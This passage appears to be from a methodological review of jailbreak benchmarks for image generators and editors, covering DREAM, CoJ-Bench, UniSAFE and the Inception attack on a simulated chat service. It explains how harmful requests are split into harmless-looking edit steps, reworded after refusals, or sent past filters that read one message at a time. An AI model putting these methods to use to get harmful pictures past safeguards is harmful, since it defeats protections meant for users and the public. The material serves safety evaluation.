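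DREAM needs only the picture that comes back, or a black image if a filter blocked it. A second model scores how closely the picture matches a written description of the harm in question. The program then minimizes the average, over the prompts x it writes, of

E_align(x) + λ·E_div(x) + (1/β)·log p(x)

The first term, E_align, is low when the picture matches the harmful description. The second, E_div, is high when the program's prompts resemble one another. The third penalizes the program for concentrating on a few prompts, where p(x) is the probability that it writes prompt x. The constants λ and β set the balance among the terms. Without the second and third terms, the program would do best by finding one prompt that works and repeating it, which would show a developer only one vulnerability.

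Li and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if an automatic classifier flagged at least one of three pictures as harmful. The gap between DREAM and fixed prompt sets was widest on models that had undergone concept erasure. With one erasure method, RECE, only 7.5% of I2P's sexual prompts succeeded, so the model would have seemed fairly safe to anyone relying on I2P, but 91.3% of DREAM's prompts succeeded. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with no erasure, the rates were 51.5% for I2P and 92.2% for DREAM. RECE had suppressed the model's response to familiar prompts for sexual pictures without removing its ability to produce them.

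Combining defenses helped more. With one filter on the text and another on the picture, DREAM's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell to 52.8%. A keyword filter, an erased model and Stable Diffusion's own picture filter together lowered it to 37.3%. Li and colleagues point out that each added filter also blocks some harmless pictures that ordinary users request.

To test commercial services, the researchers trained DREAM on openly available filters, sent a random sample of 50 prompts to each service and rated the pictures themselves. The success rate was 57.9% on Ideogram, 55.7% on DeepAI, 35.7% on Midjourney and 32.3% on DALL·E 3. But *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) retested several earlier attackers with a stricter judge and measured a success rate of 0.8% for DREAM's released prompts on DALL·E 3.

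The I2P figure measures how a model handles a fixed list of 4,703 prompts, so it can be compared directly with another model's figure. The DREAM figure comes from a search and measures how good one program became at attacking one target, which depends on how long the program trained and what it used as feedback. The search is more useful to developers who want to find weaknesses before release. To tell whether this year's filter is better than last year's, they also need a fixed set of prompts, preferably one that wasn't used to train either filter.

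### What one prompt can establish

A verified harmful picture proves that a system has a weakness, but failure to get one is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. As the RECE results show, a better search may succeed where a list of prompts did not. Single-prompt results therefore set a lower bound on a system's vulnerability. This bound usually applies to chat too, since a user can send the same prompt as an opening message. It may not hold if the chat service has guardrails that the tested interface lacked, such as a chat model that rewrites requests.

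Comparisons between filters are more reliable, as long as each filter receives the same material and the test counts false alarms. Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks with one picture classifier at two settings. When they let it wrongly block 1% of harmless pictures, 43.3% of DREAM's prompts still succeeded. When they let it block 5%, the success rate fell to 16.7%.

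A ranking of text filters based on single prompts may not hold for conversations. GPT-4o caught 91% of the prompts in JailbreakDiffBench when it could read each one whole, but a filter that sees only the current message of a conversation may never see the whole request.

Single-prompt tests cannot detect failures that arise from session memory. JailbreakDiffBench's condition for returning a picture includes the prompt, the two filters and the image model. It has no counterpart to Mem, the memory component in Zhao and colleagues' formula, so it cannot express a result that depends on an earlier message.

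A list of standalone text prompts also cannot test successive edits, because an instruction such as "remove the lighthouse" makes no sense without a picture that contains one. It also cannot show whether a service becomes more or less cautious after refusing a request.

Single prompts can serve as a control in multi-turn testing. A tester can send the final message on its own, and also the seed request. Suppose a conversation produces a forbidden picture in 35% of attempts. If the seed request alone succeeds 30% of the time, the conversation has added very little. If the seed request alone never succeeds, the successes depend on the earlier turns, and only a test that includes those turns could have found the weakness.

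## Tests that use scripted editing conversations

In a scripted conversation, the tester writes all the user's messages in advance and sends them regardless of how the system replies. Every model receives the same words, as with a fixed list of single prompts, but each message after the first builds on an earlier picture. Two benchmarks have applied this method to picture editing on a large scale. In the older, CoJ-Bench, splitting a refused request into two steps often produced the forbidden picture. In the newer, UniSAFE, four-turn conversations produced more harmful pictures than direct requests on commercial services, but fewer on open models. The lower number on open models is probably due more to some of them editing pictures badly than to their safety.

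### CoJ-Bench

Wang and colleagues built CoJ-Bench in 2024 to measure their step-by-step editing attack, Chain-of-Jailbreak. Hired annotators wrote plainly harmful image requests in nine categories: abusive language, pornography, crime, hate speech, stereotypes, physical harm, violence, child abuse and animal abuse. The researchers sent the requests to four chat services, based on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and kept only those that all four refused. That left 150 seed requests, with at least 15 in each category.

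They turned each seed into several short scripts, using an idea from Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one piece of text into another. The first message asks for a slightly altered version of the seed, and the second reverses the change. A script can leave something out and add it later, add something and remove it later, or swap something and swap it back. The altered element can be a word, a single character or part of the picture.

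The researchers split five seeds by hand and gave the results as examples to a language model, Mistral-Large-2, which split the rest. After they removed duplicates and faulty scripts, 1,070 remained, about seven per seed. Evaluators checked a sample of 200 and found that 96.5% followed the intended pattern. Among smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B refused all 200 tasks it received, and Mistral 8B produced valid scripts only 76% of the time.

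Wang and colleagues entered the scripts by hand on the companies' own websites with the default settings, so the scripts had to get past every guardrail an ordinary user would meet. Three annotators judged each result independently, and the majority decided. A script counted as successful if the service did not refuse and the picture was harmful. By this standard, 54.8% of scripts succeeded on GPT-4V, 62.3% on GPT-4o, 32.5% on Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

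The order of operations made little difference, with average success rates between 44% and 49% for the three patterns. The type of element altered mattered more, as changes to words succeeded 51% of the time, while changes to characters and to parts of the picture each succeeded 39% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a one-character change leaves the text too close to the original to get past a filter, while a change to the picture is conspicuous enough for a safeguard to detect. The second explanation fits the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where word edits succeeded 32% of the time and picture edits only 11%, but not those for GPT-4o, where picture edits succeeded slightly more often than word edits, at 72% and 67%.

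The researchers also compared their scripts with single-prompt attacks on 50 of the seeds, adding one of five stock phrases to the request, such as an emotional appeal or an instruction to ignore earlier rules. No phrase worked on more than 14% of the seeds for any service, whereas the editing scripts worked on 60% to 86%, counting a seed as a success if any of its scripts worked. Stock phrases are a weak baseline, however. An appendix lists a 57% success rate for SneakyPrompt, the program that searches for substitute words, compared with 62.3% for the editing scripts on GPT-4o. The scripts had a clearer advantage in the number of queries, needing two where SneakyPrompt needed about 25 on average.

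OpenAI had already replaced ChatGPT's image generator by July 2025, when Wang and colleagues presented the work at a conference, so the rates apply to older products. The benchmark's design still matters because later researchers face the same choices about which requests to include and what to compare them with.

### Two limits of CoJ-Bench

Wang and colleagues kept only the requests that all four services refused, so the 0% success rate they report for sending the seeds directly is a result of that selection. It doesn't measure how often the services refuse harmful requests in general, or how much they differ in strictness with plain requests. Suppose one service accepted 5% of the annotators' original requests and another accepted 40%. Both would score 0% after the selection, even though users of the second service could often get a harmful picture without any conversation.

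A single refusal is also weak evidence that a seed will always fail. Each seed had about seven scripts, so it had about seven chances to succeed. A fairer baseline would send each seed directly about seven times. Some seeds would probably succeed, although chance is unlikely to explain success rates of 28% to 62% per script.

The same problem affects an experiment with longer scripts. The researchers took 50 two-step scripts that had failed, expanded them by hand to three to five steps, and found that success rose with each added step. They say this is because harmful intent is easier to hide in smaller pieces. But some of the original scripts might have worked on a second try, and the researchers could have measured how many by resending them unchanged.

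The selection also limits which services the benchmark can test. Wang and colleagues had planned to include Midjourney and Stable Diffusion but left them out because both accepted more than 85% of the seeds, and a user has no reason to split up a request that already works. Any list of the most vulnerable services based on CoJ-Bench therefore omits two that were more permissive than those it tested.

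The other limit is that most of the scripts ask for an image of a written slogan, and only 19.3% involve pictures without one. Slogans suit the method because a tester can edit them precisely and see at once whether the right words have appeared. But anyone can put an offensive sentence on a picture with ordinary software. Wang and colleagues address this objection by arguing that an image model makes more vivid pictures, which people are more likely to share, and that their attack also works without words.

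That reply supports taking the attack seriously, but it doesn't make the overall success rate a good estimate for violent or sexual scenes. A filter that recognizes wounds or nudity may have no rule for text inside an image. Even the 39% average for picture edits doesn't isolate such scenes, because some of those scripts place a picture within a slogan. CoJ-Bench is best read as evidence that services in 2024 often failed to connect a harmless-looking edit with the picture it would complete. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and base a proposed defense on it.

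### UniSAFE: one target in four forms

UniSAFE, published in March 2026, addresses the missing baseline by comparing a conversation with a direct request for the same picture. Lee and colleagues start with a picture that a model should not make, then write several ways to get the model to produce it. The image tests have 781 of these target pictures in seven categories: violence, sexual content, hate, dangerous or illegal activity, forgery, violations of legal rights, and disturbing material.

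Each target begins as a trigger, the smallest concrete element that makes a picture violate the rules. The researchers collected candidates from company policies and incident reports, added others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed near-duplicates. Experts chose 20 triggers for each of 15 subcategories. Gemini then placed each trigger in a plausible scene to produce a full description of the target picture.

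To see how one description becomes four tests, suppose again that a service bans harmless pictures of a lighthouse with a sailing boat. The boat is the trigger, and the target description is a lighthouse at dusk with a boat passing in front of it.

- The direct request is the target description itself, which the tester sends as a single prompt.
- For the edit, the tester uploads a picture of the lighthouse and an empty sea, with an instruction that leads the model to add the boat.
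- For the composition, the tester uploads one picture of the lighthouse and another of the boat, and asks the model to combine them.
- In the four-turn conversation, the model first draws the lighthouse. The second message introduces a small change, the third prepares the scene for a boat, and the fourth brings the boat in.

Each input picture and instruction is meant to look harmless on its own. Two experts reviewed each set, with a third to settle disagreements, and rejected it if the target was not clearly harmful or if any of the four routes could not plausibly lead to it. In the four-turn test, each new instruction edits the previous picture, so a picture that comes out badly in the second turn can spoil all the later ones.

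The table gives the share of tests that produced a harmful picture, for the two commercial systems and four of the open models. A dash means the model does not support the task.

| Model | Direct request | One edit | Two pictures combined | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% |
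| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% |
| SEED-X | 57.8% | 44.4% | – | 23.0% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

On the commercial systems, four-turn conversations produced harmful images more often than direct requests did, by 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5. With 781 targets, the 95% margin of error for such a difference is roughly four to five points, so the Gemini result is fairly secure and the GPT-5 result is borderline. All three automatic judges in the study found an increase for both systems, so the finding is less likely to be due to one judge's bias.

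Conversation length seems to account for very little of this increase. A single edit of an uploaded picture raised the rate to 29.0% for GPT-5 and 51.6% for Gemini, and four turns added only 2.3 points to each, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 was most vulnerable to the combination of two pictures, which takes one turn. These figures suggest that the main weakness is in judging a picture and an instruction together, and that it matters less whether the picture came from an earlier turn or an upload.

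The baseline in UniSAFE is also biased, because Lee and colleagues worded the target descriptions so that simple filters would not reject them outright, and the direct request uses that wording unchanged. The 26.4% success rate against GPT-5 is therefore for softened requests, and blunt ones would presumably have succeeded less often. Starting from prompts that already evade some filters may lead UniSAFE to understate the effect of a conversation, whereas CoJ-Bench exaggerates it by starting from a success rate of zero. A test that sent a blunt request, a softened one and a conversation for each target could separate the effect of the wording from that of the turns.

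The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to build the test on which it performed worse than GPT-5. It made the starting pictures, and the researchers dropped any sample for which it refused to make one. The remaining samples are more likely to be ones its filters accept, which may have raised its failure rate relative to GPT-5's.

### Why the open models move in the other direction

UniSAFE includes eight open models that can complete both the direct request and the four-turn conversation. All eight produced fewer harmful pictures in the conversation, and their average rate fell from about 60% for direct requests to 37.4% for four turns, lower than the commercial average of 42.6%. If these rates were read as a safety ranking, models without any guardrails would appear to resist multi-turn attacks better than commercial services with several.

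This is partly because the open models had no working filter. Lee and colleagues found that these models never refused a request or returned an error. Splitting a request across turns helps an attacker only if something would have blocked the whole request. Otherwise, the extra turns only give the model more chances to make a mistake.

This explains the missing increase but not the decrease. OmniGen2 refused nothing, so the 82.6% of its conversations that did not end in a harmful picture must have ended in one the judges considered harmless. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often fail to understand the more complex instructions and produce something arbitrary, which tends to be safe. They also found that, in the complex tasks, a smaller share of the pictures from open models were severely harmful than of those from commercial systems. That fits their explanation, though it does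 not show whether a model misunderstood an instruction, drew the result badly or lost something from an earlier turn.

The other columns of the table help to narrow this down. A direct request describes the target in full, while an editing instruction only hints at it, so a model that is bad at following hints should do worse on a single edit than on a direct request. OmniGen2's rate fell from 55.8% for direct requests to 44.9% for a single edit. It then fell much further over four turns, to 17.4%, which suggests that errors accumulated. Six of the eight open models had a lower rate for four turns than for one edit, while the other two, BAGEL and UniLiP, had a higher one.

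Lee and colleagues used the basic version of Qwen-Image for direct requests and another version, Qwen-Image-Edit, for editing, so the drop from 73.1% to 53.9% may partly reflect differences between the two. Qwen-Image's rate for four turns is identical to Gemini's, but probably for a different reason. Gemini blocked some of the conversations, whereas Qwen-Image blocked none but failed to produce the harmful picture in 46% of them.

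The same confusion can arise with models that produce text instead of pictures. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) tested models on questions that each involved several pictures. Models that understood the questions better gave more harmful answers, and some of the others appeared safe only because they had misunderstood.

Lee and colleagues tried to separate safety from failure to follow instructions with a self-awareness score. After a model produces a picture, it judges whether that picture is unsafe, and the score measures how often it agrees with an outside judge:

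SAS = (1/N) Σ 𝕀[R(yⱼ) = S(yⱼ)]

Here N is the number of responses, yⱼ is one response, R is the outside judge's verdict, S is the model's own verdict, and 𝕀 is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. The score measures how well a model recognizes harm, but it cannot detect poor editing. Suppose a model botches all 100 of its conversations and produces 100 harmless pictures. If it calls each of them harmless, it agrees with the judge every time and gets a perfect score of 1. It would seem safe and good at judging its own output, even though it hadn't blocked anything.

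### How pictures deteriorate over repeated edits

Research on ordinary, harmless editing shows how errors can build up. In a simple model where each edit works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k edits all work is pᵏ. With p = 0.73, the chance that three edits all work is 0.73³, or about 39%. A four-turn UniSAFE conversation also has three edits.

Measured results are close to this for some models and much worse for others. *EditAgent* (2026) reports how well models followed harmless instructions over three turns. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 73.1% on the first turn and 38.4% on the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fell from 70.7% to 35.4%, and Qwen-Image-Edit fell from 72.9% to 22.6%. A test of single edits would have rated the three models about equally and missed Qwen-Image-Edit's larger drop over several turns.

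Image quality can also decline over a conversation. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025), which introduced the benchmark behind those scores, tracked a human-preference score over three turns. The score fell from 4.6 to 3.5 for OmniGen, the predecessor of OmniGen2, and from 3.7 to 1.9 for AnyEdit, another open editor. It barely changed for GPT-Image-1 and rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The commercial models were therefore better able to complete a harmful conversation when their filters didn't block it.

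Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026), in *ACEdit*, explain why this deterioration happens. Developers usually train an editor on clean pictures, but from the second turn onward it has to work on its own output. Each edit introduces small errors in color or texture, so the next edit starts from a picture slightly less like those in the training data, and the errors compound. Even an instruction to keep the picture as it is can make it worse.

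To measure this, Dorfman and colleagues applied ten successive edits to each of 252 real photographs. They made the edits with FLUX.2 Klein, an open model, and used an automatic judge to score the final pictures from 1 to 5. Image quality averaged 2.73, compared with 3.57 for the untouched photographs. The model scored 3.03 for preserving what it was not supposed to change and 3.31 for following the instructions. A slower version of the same model scored much lower on quality (1.42) and preservation (1.08), but still scored 3.10 for following instructions. A picture can therefore deteriorate badly and still show much of what the user asked for.

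That matters for safety tests because a judge may still recognize a harmful element in an ugly picture. Deterioration should protect a model mainly when the harm depends on details from earlier turns. For example, Dorfman and colleagues had FLUX.2 Klein replace a dog with a cat and a living room with a beach, then change both back, repeating this over 40 edits. The pictures remained coherent to the end because the model kept drawing new content and never had to preserve old details for long. Deterioration should therefore weaken a script less when the last message introduces the harmful element than when the element is spread over all the turns. A picture can also be harmful even if some of the earlier edits failed, which may explain how Qwen-Image produced harmful pictures in more than half of its conversations despite its low score for harmless editing.

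The number of turns is also a poor predictor of how often a model's edits will fail. On a separate set of 100 sessions, the standard version of FLUX.2 Klein completed the first three edits in 89% of sessions and all ten in 49%. The slower version did so in 65% and 9%. If these rates held in harmful conversations, the slower version would look safer after three edits and much safer after ten, even if neither version had a guardrail.

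Any protection that comes from poor editing is unlikely to last. Dorfman and colleagues trained FLUX.2 Klein on chains of its own edits, guided by a teacher model that worked from the original picture and all the instructions so far, so it did not inherit the accumulated errors. This raised the preservation score from 3.03 to 3.85 without reducing how well the model followed instructions. The training took about 4.4 hours on one graphics processor. They did not test harmful requests, but a developer who relied on OmniGen2's 17.4% as a safety margin could lose it through an update meant only to improve editing. Newer open models have already improved. In EditAgent's comparison, a later version of Qwen-Image-Edit scored 39.2% on the third turn, slightly above GPT-Image-1.

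### A control for editing ability

The success rate of a conversation combines two things that a tester needs to measure separately. In a simplified form,

s = a × e

where s is the share of conversations that yield a harmful picture, a is the share that the guardrails let through, and e is the share of those in which the model manages to make the picture. For OmniGen2, which blocked nothing, a is 1, so e must equal its success rate of 0.174. For GPT-5, s is 0.313 but e is unknown. If GPT-5 could complete 90% of the conversations when nothing blocked it, its guardrails let through about 35%. If it could complete only 40%, they let through about 78%. The same published rate is compatible with fairly strong guardrails and with weak ones.

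A tester could estimate how often a model would complete the harmful scripts without guardrails by giving each script a harmless twin. The twin would have the same number of turns and the same kinds of edits, such as adding an object or changing a pose, but would lead to an acceptable picture. Suppose two models each produce harmful pictures in 17% of conversations, and so have the same attack success rate. If the first completes 20% of the harmless twins, it has produced about 85% of the harmful pictures it could have made (0.17 / 0.20), and its guardrails have stopped only about 15%. If the second completes 85% of the twins, it has produced about 20% of the harmful pictures it could have made (0.17 / 0.85), and its guardrails have stopped about 80%.

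The harmless twins would have to be as difficult as the harmful versions, which is hard to guarantee. The judge should look for the counterpart of the harmful element and not require every edit to be perfect, because a picture can be harmful even if some edits are flawed. If a model completes the twins but draws the harmful versions badly because its developers removed such pictures from the training data, that should count as safety, since the weakness is specific to harmful content. If a service refuses a harmless twin, the tester should record excessive blocking and leave the refusal out of the estimate of e.

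Dorfman and colleagues used a control of this kind for the opposite purpose. They wanted to know whether their editor preserved pictures well, but an editor can preserve a picture perfectly by ignoring the instructions, so they scored instruction following separately. To check the judge, they showed it 20 original photographs in place of the edited ones, and it gave every one the lowest score. In CoJ-Bench or UniSAFE, a model that returned the first picture unchanged would get the best possible result. Failure to follow editing instructions could partly explain why picture edits rarely worked on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Wang and colleagues did not test how well the services carried out harmless edits.

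*FVH-Bench* (2026) tests single prompts and measures ability separately from safety. It covers pictures that could serve a harmful purpose without looking shocking, and it reports whether the model refused, how well the picture matched the prompt, whether the picture realized the harm, and whether someone could use it for that purpose. The eleven models rarely refused, and nine of them scored above 4 on average for matching the prompt. Any protection for users in that test clearly did not come from the models being unable to follow the prompts. The same four measurements would be useful after every turn of a conversation.

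UniSAFE's judges rate only the fourth picture. If the third picture is harmful but the fourth is not, the conversation counts as safe even though the user received a harmful picture. Rating every picture would catch these cases and show which edit failed.

A tester could also replace the model's third picture with one that shows exactly what the first three messages asked for, then send the final instruction. If the success rate rises sharply, accumulated errors had been preventing the harmful picture. If it stays low and the model does well on the harmless twin, the model probably has some real resistance to the final request.

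## Tests that simulate a chat service and an attacker who reacts to refusals

A person usually tries something else after a refusal, but a scripted conversation stays the same. To test a chat service against attackers who adapt, Zhao and colleagues built VisionFlow, a simulated service, and Inception, a program that changes its next message after a refusal. On their main set of prompts, Inception obtained a harmful picture for 32.3% of requests, compared with 12.3% for the best older method. These rates apply to VisionFlow with one choice of filters, memory and image model. An earlier version of the experiment, with other choices, produced quite different rates.

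### Why the researchers built their own service

When the project began, there was no convenient way to run such a test on a real product. A program could send thousands of requests through an image model's programming interface, but these interfaces mostly handled each request separately. The chat products had session memory, but someone had to type in the messages. For the first version of *Inception*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out their conversations on a simulated service and then entered them in ChatGPT by hand.

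A simulator also lets researchers inspect and change the parts of the chat service. Companies rarely reveal which filter blocked a message or what the memory passed on to the image model. In their simulated service, the researchers could replace one type of memory with another while keeping the filters the same, or switch the filters off to see how much of a request the memory preserved.

### How VisionFlow handles a message

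The researchers modeled VisionFlow on OpenAI's description of DALL·E 3 and built it with LangChain. Each turn goes through the same steps:

1. The input filter screens the new message on its own.
2. If the message passes, the memory component joins it to the earlier ones to form a single input.
3. The image model generates a picture from that input.
4. The output filter screens the picture.
5. VisionFlow stores the message for the next turn if it got through the checks, and otherwise discards it.

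If either filter blocks something, the attacker learns only that the generation failed.

The last step helps an attacker who works by trial and error, because the simulated service is no more likely to refuse after ten refusals than after one. A real chat service may keep its refusals in the history or suspend the attacker's account.

VisionFlow also lacks a chat model, so it cannot reproduce a refusal based on such a model's understanding of the conversation. *PC²* (2026), a study of attacks that produce politically controversial pictures, reports that the chat model in commercial products also inspects the finished image before returning it.

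### The attacker and its results

Inception spreads a harmful request over several turns and divides any refused part further, until everything has gone through or its budget runs out.

The researchers took 100 seed requests from the VBCDE set, which covers violence, gore, illegal activities, discrimination and pornography, and 30 from UnsafeDiff. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated the images, OpenAI's moderation tools screened both the messages and the images, and the memory held the full chat history. An attack succeeded if an image got past both filters and GPT-4o judged it unsafe.

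Inception succeeded on 32.3% of the VBCDE requests and 28.7% of those from UnsafeDiff. Its 20-point lead over the best older method on VBCDE is too large to attribute to chance, since the margin of error for a difference with 100 prompts is about 11 points. Inception also succeeded on 26.8% of the 1,000 I2P prompts that the dataset's own scores rated most likely to produce inappropriate images, compared with 9.2% for DACA and 2.4% for Chain-of-Attack, the adapted chatbot attack. Translating the messages did not weaken the attack on UnsafeDiff, where it succeeded on 31.3% of requests in French and 32.3% in German.

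Successful attacks took an average of 12.2 messages on VBCDE and 10.3 on UnsafeDiff. Under the 2025 version's definition, this average excludes failed attacks, so it understates how many messages an attacker would send per request. In the published pseudocode, the message count restarts each time the program divides a refused part. If the actual code works the same way, the message budget limits only each round of dividing, so the whole conversation can be much longer.

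A separate limit sets how many times a language model may reword a refused part. When Zhao and colleagues raised it from 5 to 30, the success rate on UnsafeDiff rose from 22.7% to 33.7%. The test used only 30 prompts, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points, and the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Even so, a published success rate for an adaptive attacker depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow.

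### How much the conversation contributed

The comparison with older methods doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation, because DACA sends a single prompt while Inception can retry repeatedly after failing, and the two also word their requests differently. The 2025 version has better controls, in which the researchers switched off one half of Inception at a time. The service in that version used the image model ShuttleDiffusion and four older filters, two for text and two for pictures.

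| Version of the attack | VBCDE (100 prompts) | UnsafeDiff (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 45% | 40% |
| Rewords the request without dividing it | 42% | 26% |
| Divides the request but drops any refused part | 39% | 26% |

The attack that only rewords is close to a single-turn control, because it doesn't spread the request over several messages. On VBCDE its success rate was three points lower than the full attack's, a difference that could easily be chance. On UnsafeDiff it was 14 points lower. Over both sets, the full attack succeeded on 65 of 150 requests and rewording alone on 55. Zhao and colleagues conclude that dividing the request substantially improves the attack. The UnsafeDiff results support this, but in that setup an attacker could have obtained most of the full attack's number of harmful pictures without using session memory.

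The version that drops refused parts resembles a scripted conversation, because it moves on to the next message whatever the service replies. It succeeded on 52 of the 150 requests, 13 fewer than the full attack. The dropped parts tend to contain what made the request harmful, so the conversation often ended with a harmless picture. A benchmark with fixed messages would miss the full attack's extra successes.

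The researchers also sent each successful conversation a second time, unchanged. The attack worked again in 82% of cases on VBCDE and 75% on UnsafeDiff, so most successes were repeatable, although finding them had required an adaptive search. If an attack had to work twice to count, the success rate would fall from 45% to 37% on VBCDE and from 40% to 30% on UnsafeDiff.

### What changes when the parts change

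In the 2025 version, Inception succeeded on 40% of the UnsafeDiff prompts when the memory kept the full history and on 30% when it kept a summary. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a memory that conveys the whole request more faithfully helps both honest users and attackers. This fits their measurements with the filters off, in which the full history scored 0.86 and 0.88 for similarity to the original prompts of the two sets, higher than either of the other types of memory.

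They chose the full history for their main experiment because it worked best. But they say DALL·E 3 uses summaries, so the main results come from a type of memory that seems easier to exploit than that of the product they were modeling. It is hard to tell how much easier, because ten points on 50 prompts is a difference of five requests, and the summaries came from BART, a language model from 2019. A current chat model would probably lose less of the request when summarizing, though it might also detect its purpose.

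The researchers tried twelve combinations of the older filters on VBCDE, and Inception's success rate stayed between 45% and 54%. With both text filters on, it was 48% with no picture filter, 54% with one and 45% with both. Adding a filter can only block more pictures, so the rise to 54% is probably chance, since the margin of error is about ten points. A less likely explanation, which applies only to adaptive attackers, is that an extra refusal makes the attacking program try again, and the new attempt may work better than the old one would have.

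Inception's lead over the best competing method on VBCDE grew from 5 percentage points to 20 in the later version of the experiment, which used OpenAI's moderation tools instead of the older filters. Inception's success rate fell from 45% to 32.3%, while the best competing rate fell from 40% to 12.3%. The image model also changed, but that probably isn't the reason. When the researchers ran the later setup with three different image models, including the one from 2025, Inception's rate on VBCDE varied only from 31.7% to 34.3%. The filters are a more likely cause, although the researchers also revised the attack between the two versions.

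Neither pair of numbers is an estimate for ChatGPT or Gemini. With different filters, the attack success rate could be well outside this range, and the advantage of a conversation over a single prompt could be large or negligible.

### From the simulator to a product

The input filter in the VisionFlow simulator reads only the current message, so the weakness that Inception exploits is built in. The experiment measures how often the attack works on a service with that weakness, but it cannot show that commercial services have it.

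Zhao and colleagues defend the design as realistic, mainly because some systems combine the turns as numbers, so a text filter has no combined sentence to read. That reason doesn't apply to their main setup, where the full-history memory joins the messages into ordinary text. A filter placed after the memory could read that text, as OpenAI's check on its image generator's input does. Whether companies screen only the newest message may vary by product and year.

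The assumption that the filter never sees the messages together affects the result less than one might expect. About two-thirds of the requests failed even under that assumption, and checking the joined text lowered Inception's success rate only modestly. This small drop is evidence against the objection that the simulator's design determined the outcome.

VisionFlow's output filter involves another assumption, which may matter more. The simulator screens pictures with one model and judges success with a stronger one, GPT-4o. If the researchers had also used GPT-4o as the output filter, it would have blocked nearly every picture it counted as a success, and the measured success rate would have been close to zero. In the 2025 version, they assume that services don't use such a model because it would add too much delay and computing cost. In the later version, they call GPT-4o unsuitable as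 a filter because it missed 6.3% of the unsafe pictures in a check against human labels.

That is a weak reason to prefer the tool they used, because OpenAI's moderation tool missed far more harmful pictures than GPT-4o did in Jin and colleagues' test of picture filters. The argument about cost was stronger, but OpenAI now has a reasoning model inspect finished images, so at least one large company accepts that expense.

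Tests on commercial services partly answer the objection, because they show that the weakness is not confined to the simulator. In 2025 the researchers entered conversations from the simulator into ChatGPT, which used DALL·E 3 at the time, and obtained harmful pictures. They show a selection of the pictures but give no success rate. In the 2026 paper, Zhao and colleagues report that the attack also works on commercial platforms, and they informed the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

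A harmful picture from ChatGPT doesn't show which part of the service failed, though. The cause could be an input filter that reads one message at a time, as in VisionFlow, or a lenient output filter. The picture also doesn't show whether a single message would have produced it. Replaying conversations can also make a product look safer than it is. The messages in the 2025 test had been adapted to the simulator's refusals, while an attacker working directly on ChatGPT could have adapted them to ChatGPT's.

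A better check on the simulator would compare the two systems one conversation at a time. Suppose researchers run the same 100 conversations on VisionFlow and on a product, and 32 succeed on each. The totals would match even if most of the successful conversations were different. If the two systems' results were unrelated, about ten conversations would succeed on both by chance (0.32 × 0.32 × 100). The simulator is a useful model of the product only if the overlap is much larger than ten. Ideally, both systems would also block the failed conversations at the same turn.

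### Testing adaptive attackers on real session memory

Testers no longer need a simulator to get session memory. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes one interface for single requests and another, the Responses API, for refining a picture over several turns. xAI's *Image Generation Tool* (August 2026) describes a similar service, in which Grok can edit pictures from earlier turns. xAI's service also returns the prompt that the chat model wrote for the image model. Testers can read that prompt to see whether the chat model combined the parts of a divided request, which used to be possible only in a simulator.

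A developer's interface still differs from the chat product. *PC²* points out that web platforms often add hidden layers that manage the interaction, and it treats these platforms as the most realistic place to study attacks. But a developer's interface does include the company's own chat model and image model, while VisionFlow uses substitutes for both.

The 2026 tests use either real session memory or an adaptive attacker, but rarely both. Leng and colleagues ran their picture stories with real session memory and describe an attacker who can adjust each instruction after seeing the previous pictures, but the messages in their experiment were fixed. Lee and colleagues present their four-turn editing test as a measure of resistance to gradual escalation, but it also follows a script.

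Other tests have an adaptive attacker but don't require the service to remember anything. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an attack program that keeps a running estimate of how the target's defenses work, uses it to revise a group of candidate prompts, and stores successful strategies for later use. In an example from Microsoft's *Azure SQL Memory Attacks*, a language model writes prompts meant to get a harmful picture from an image generator, and a second model scores each result. The first model uses the scores, and any blocks by the content filters, to write its next prompt. Microsoft calls the method multi-turn, and a database records every exchange for the tester, but the image generator doesn't need to use that database.

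*OrchJail* (2026) tests agents that answer one prompt by using several image tools in succession. Each step appears harmless, but together the steps produce a harmful picture. This is a single-turn attack because the user sends only one message, and an input filter can read the whole prompt. It still resembles a multi-turn jailbreak because checking each step separately can miss the harm in the combined result. According to xAI, Grok can also generate a picture and then edit it within a single request, so the distinction between one turn and several steps already matters for commercial services.

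An adaptive program like Inception could now run directly on one of the conversational interfaces. The most informative control would be the same program sending the same number of messages, each in a new session, so that the program could still learn from refusals but the service would have no record of earlier messages. The difference between the two success rates would measure how much session memory helps the attacker. Researchers could then repeat both tests with VisionFlow and check whether it predicts that difference.

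## What an attack success rate counts

The 32.3% that Zhao and colleagues report for Inception is a share of seed requests, and the program could send many messages for each one. The 62.3% for GPT-4o in CoJ-Bench is a share of two-message scripts, and the 31.3% for GPT-5 in UniSAFE is a share of four-turn conversations. DREAM's 92.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a share of prompts, each with three chances to produce a harmful picture. These four attack success rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks or the services.

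*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but most studies report the share of goals that an attacker reached, whether in one attempt or in hundreds. The paper likens comparing rates based on different numbers of attempts to a medical trial that measures two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for an old one. The new drug could look better even if both worked equally well.

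### Five rates

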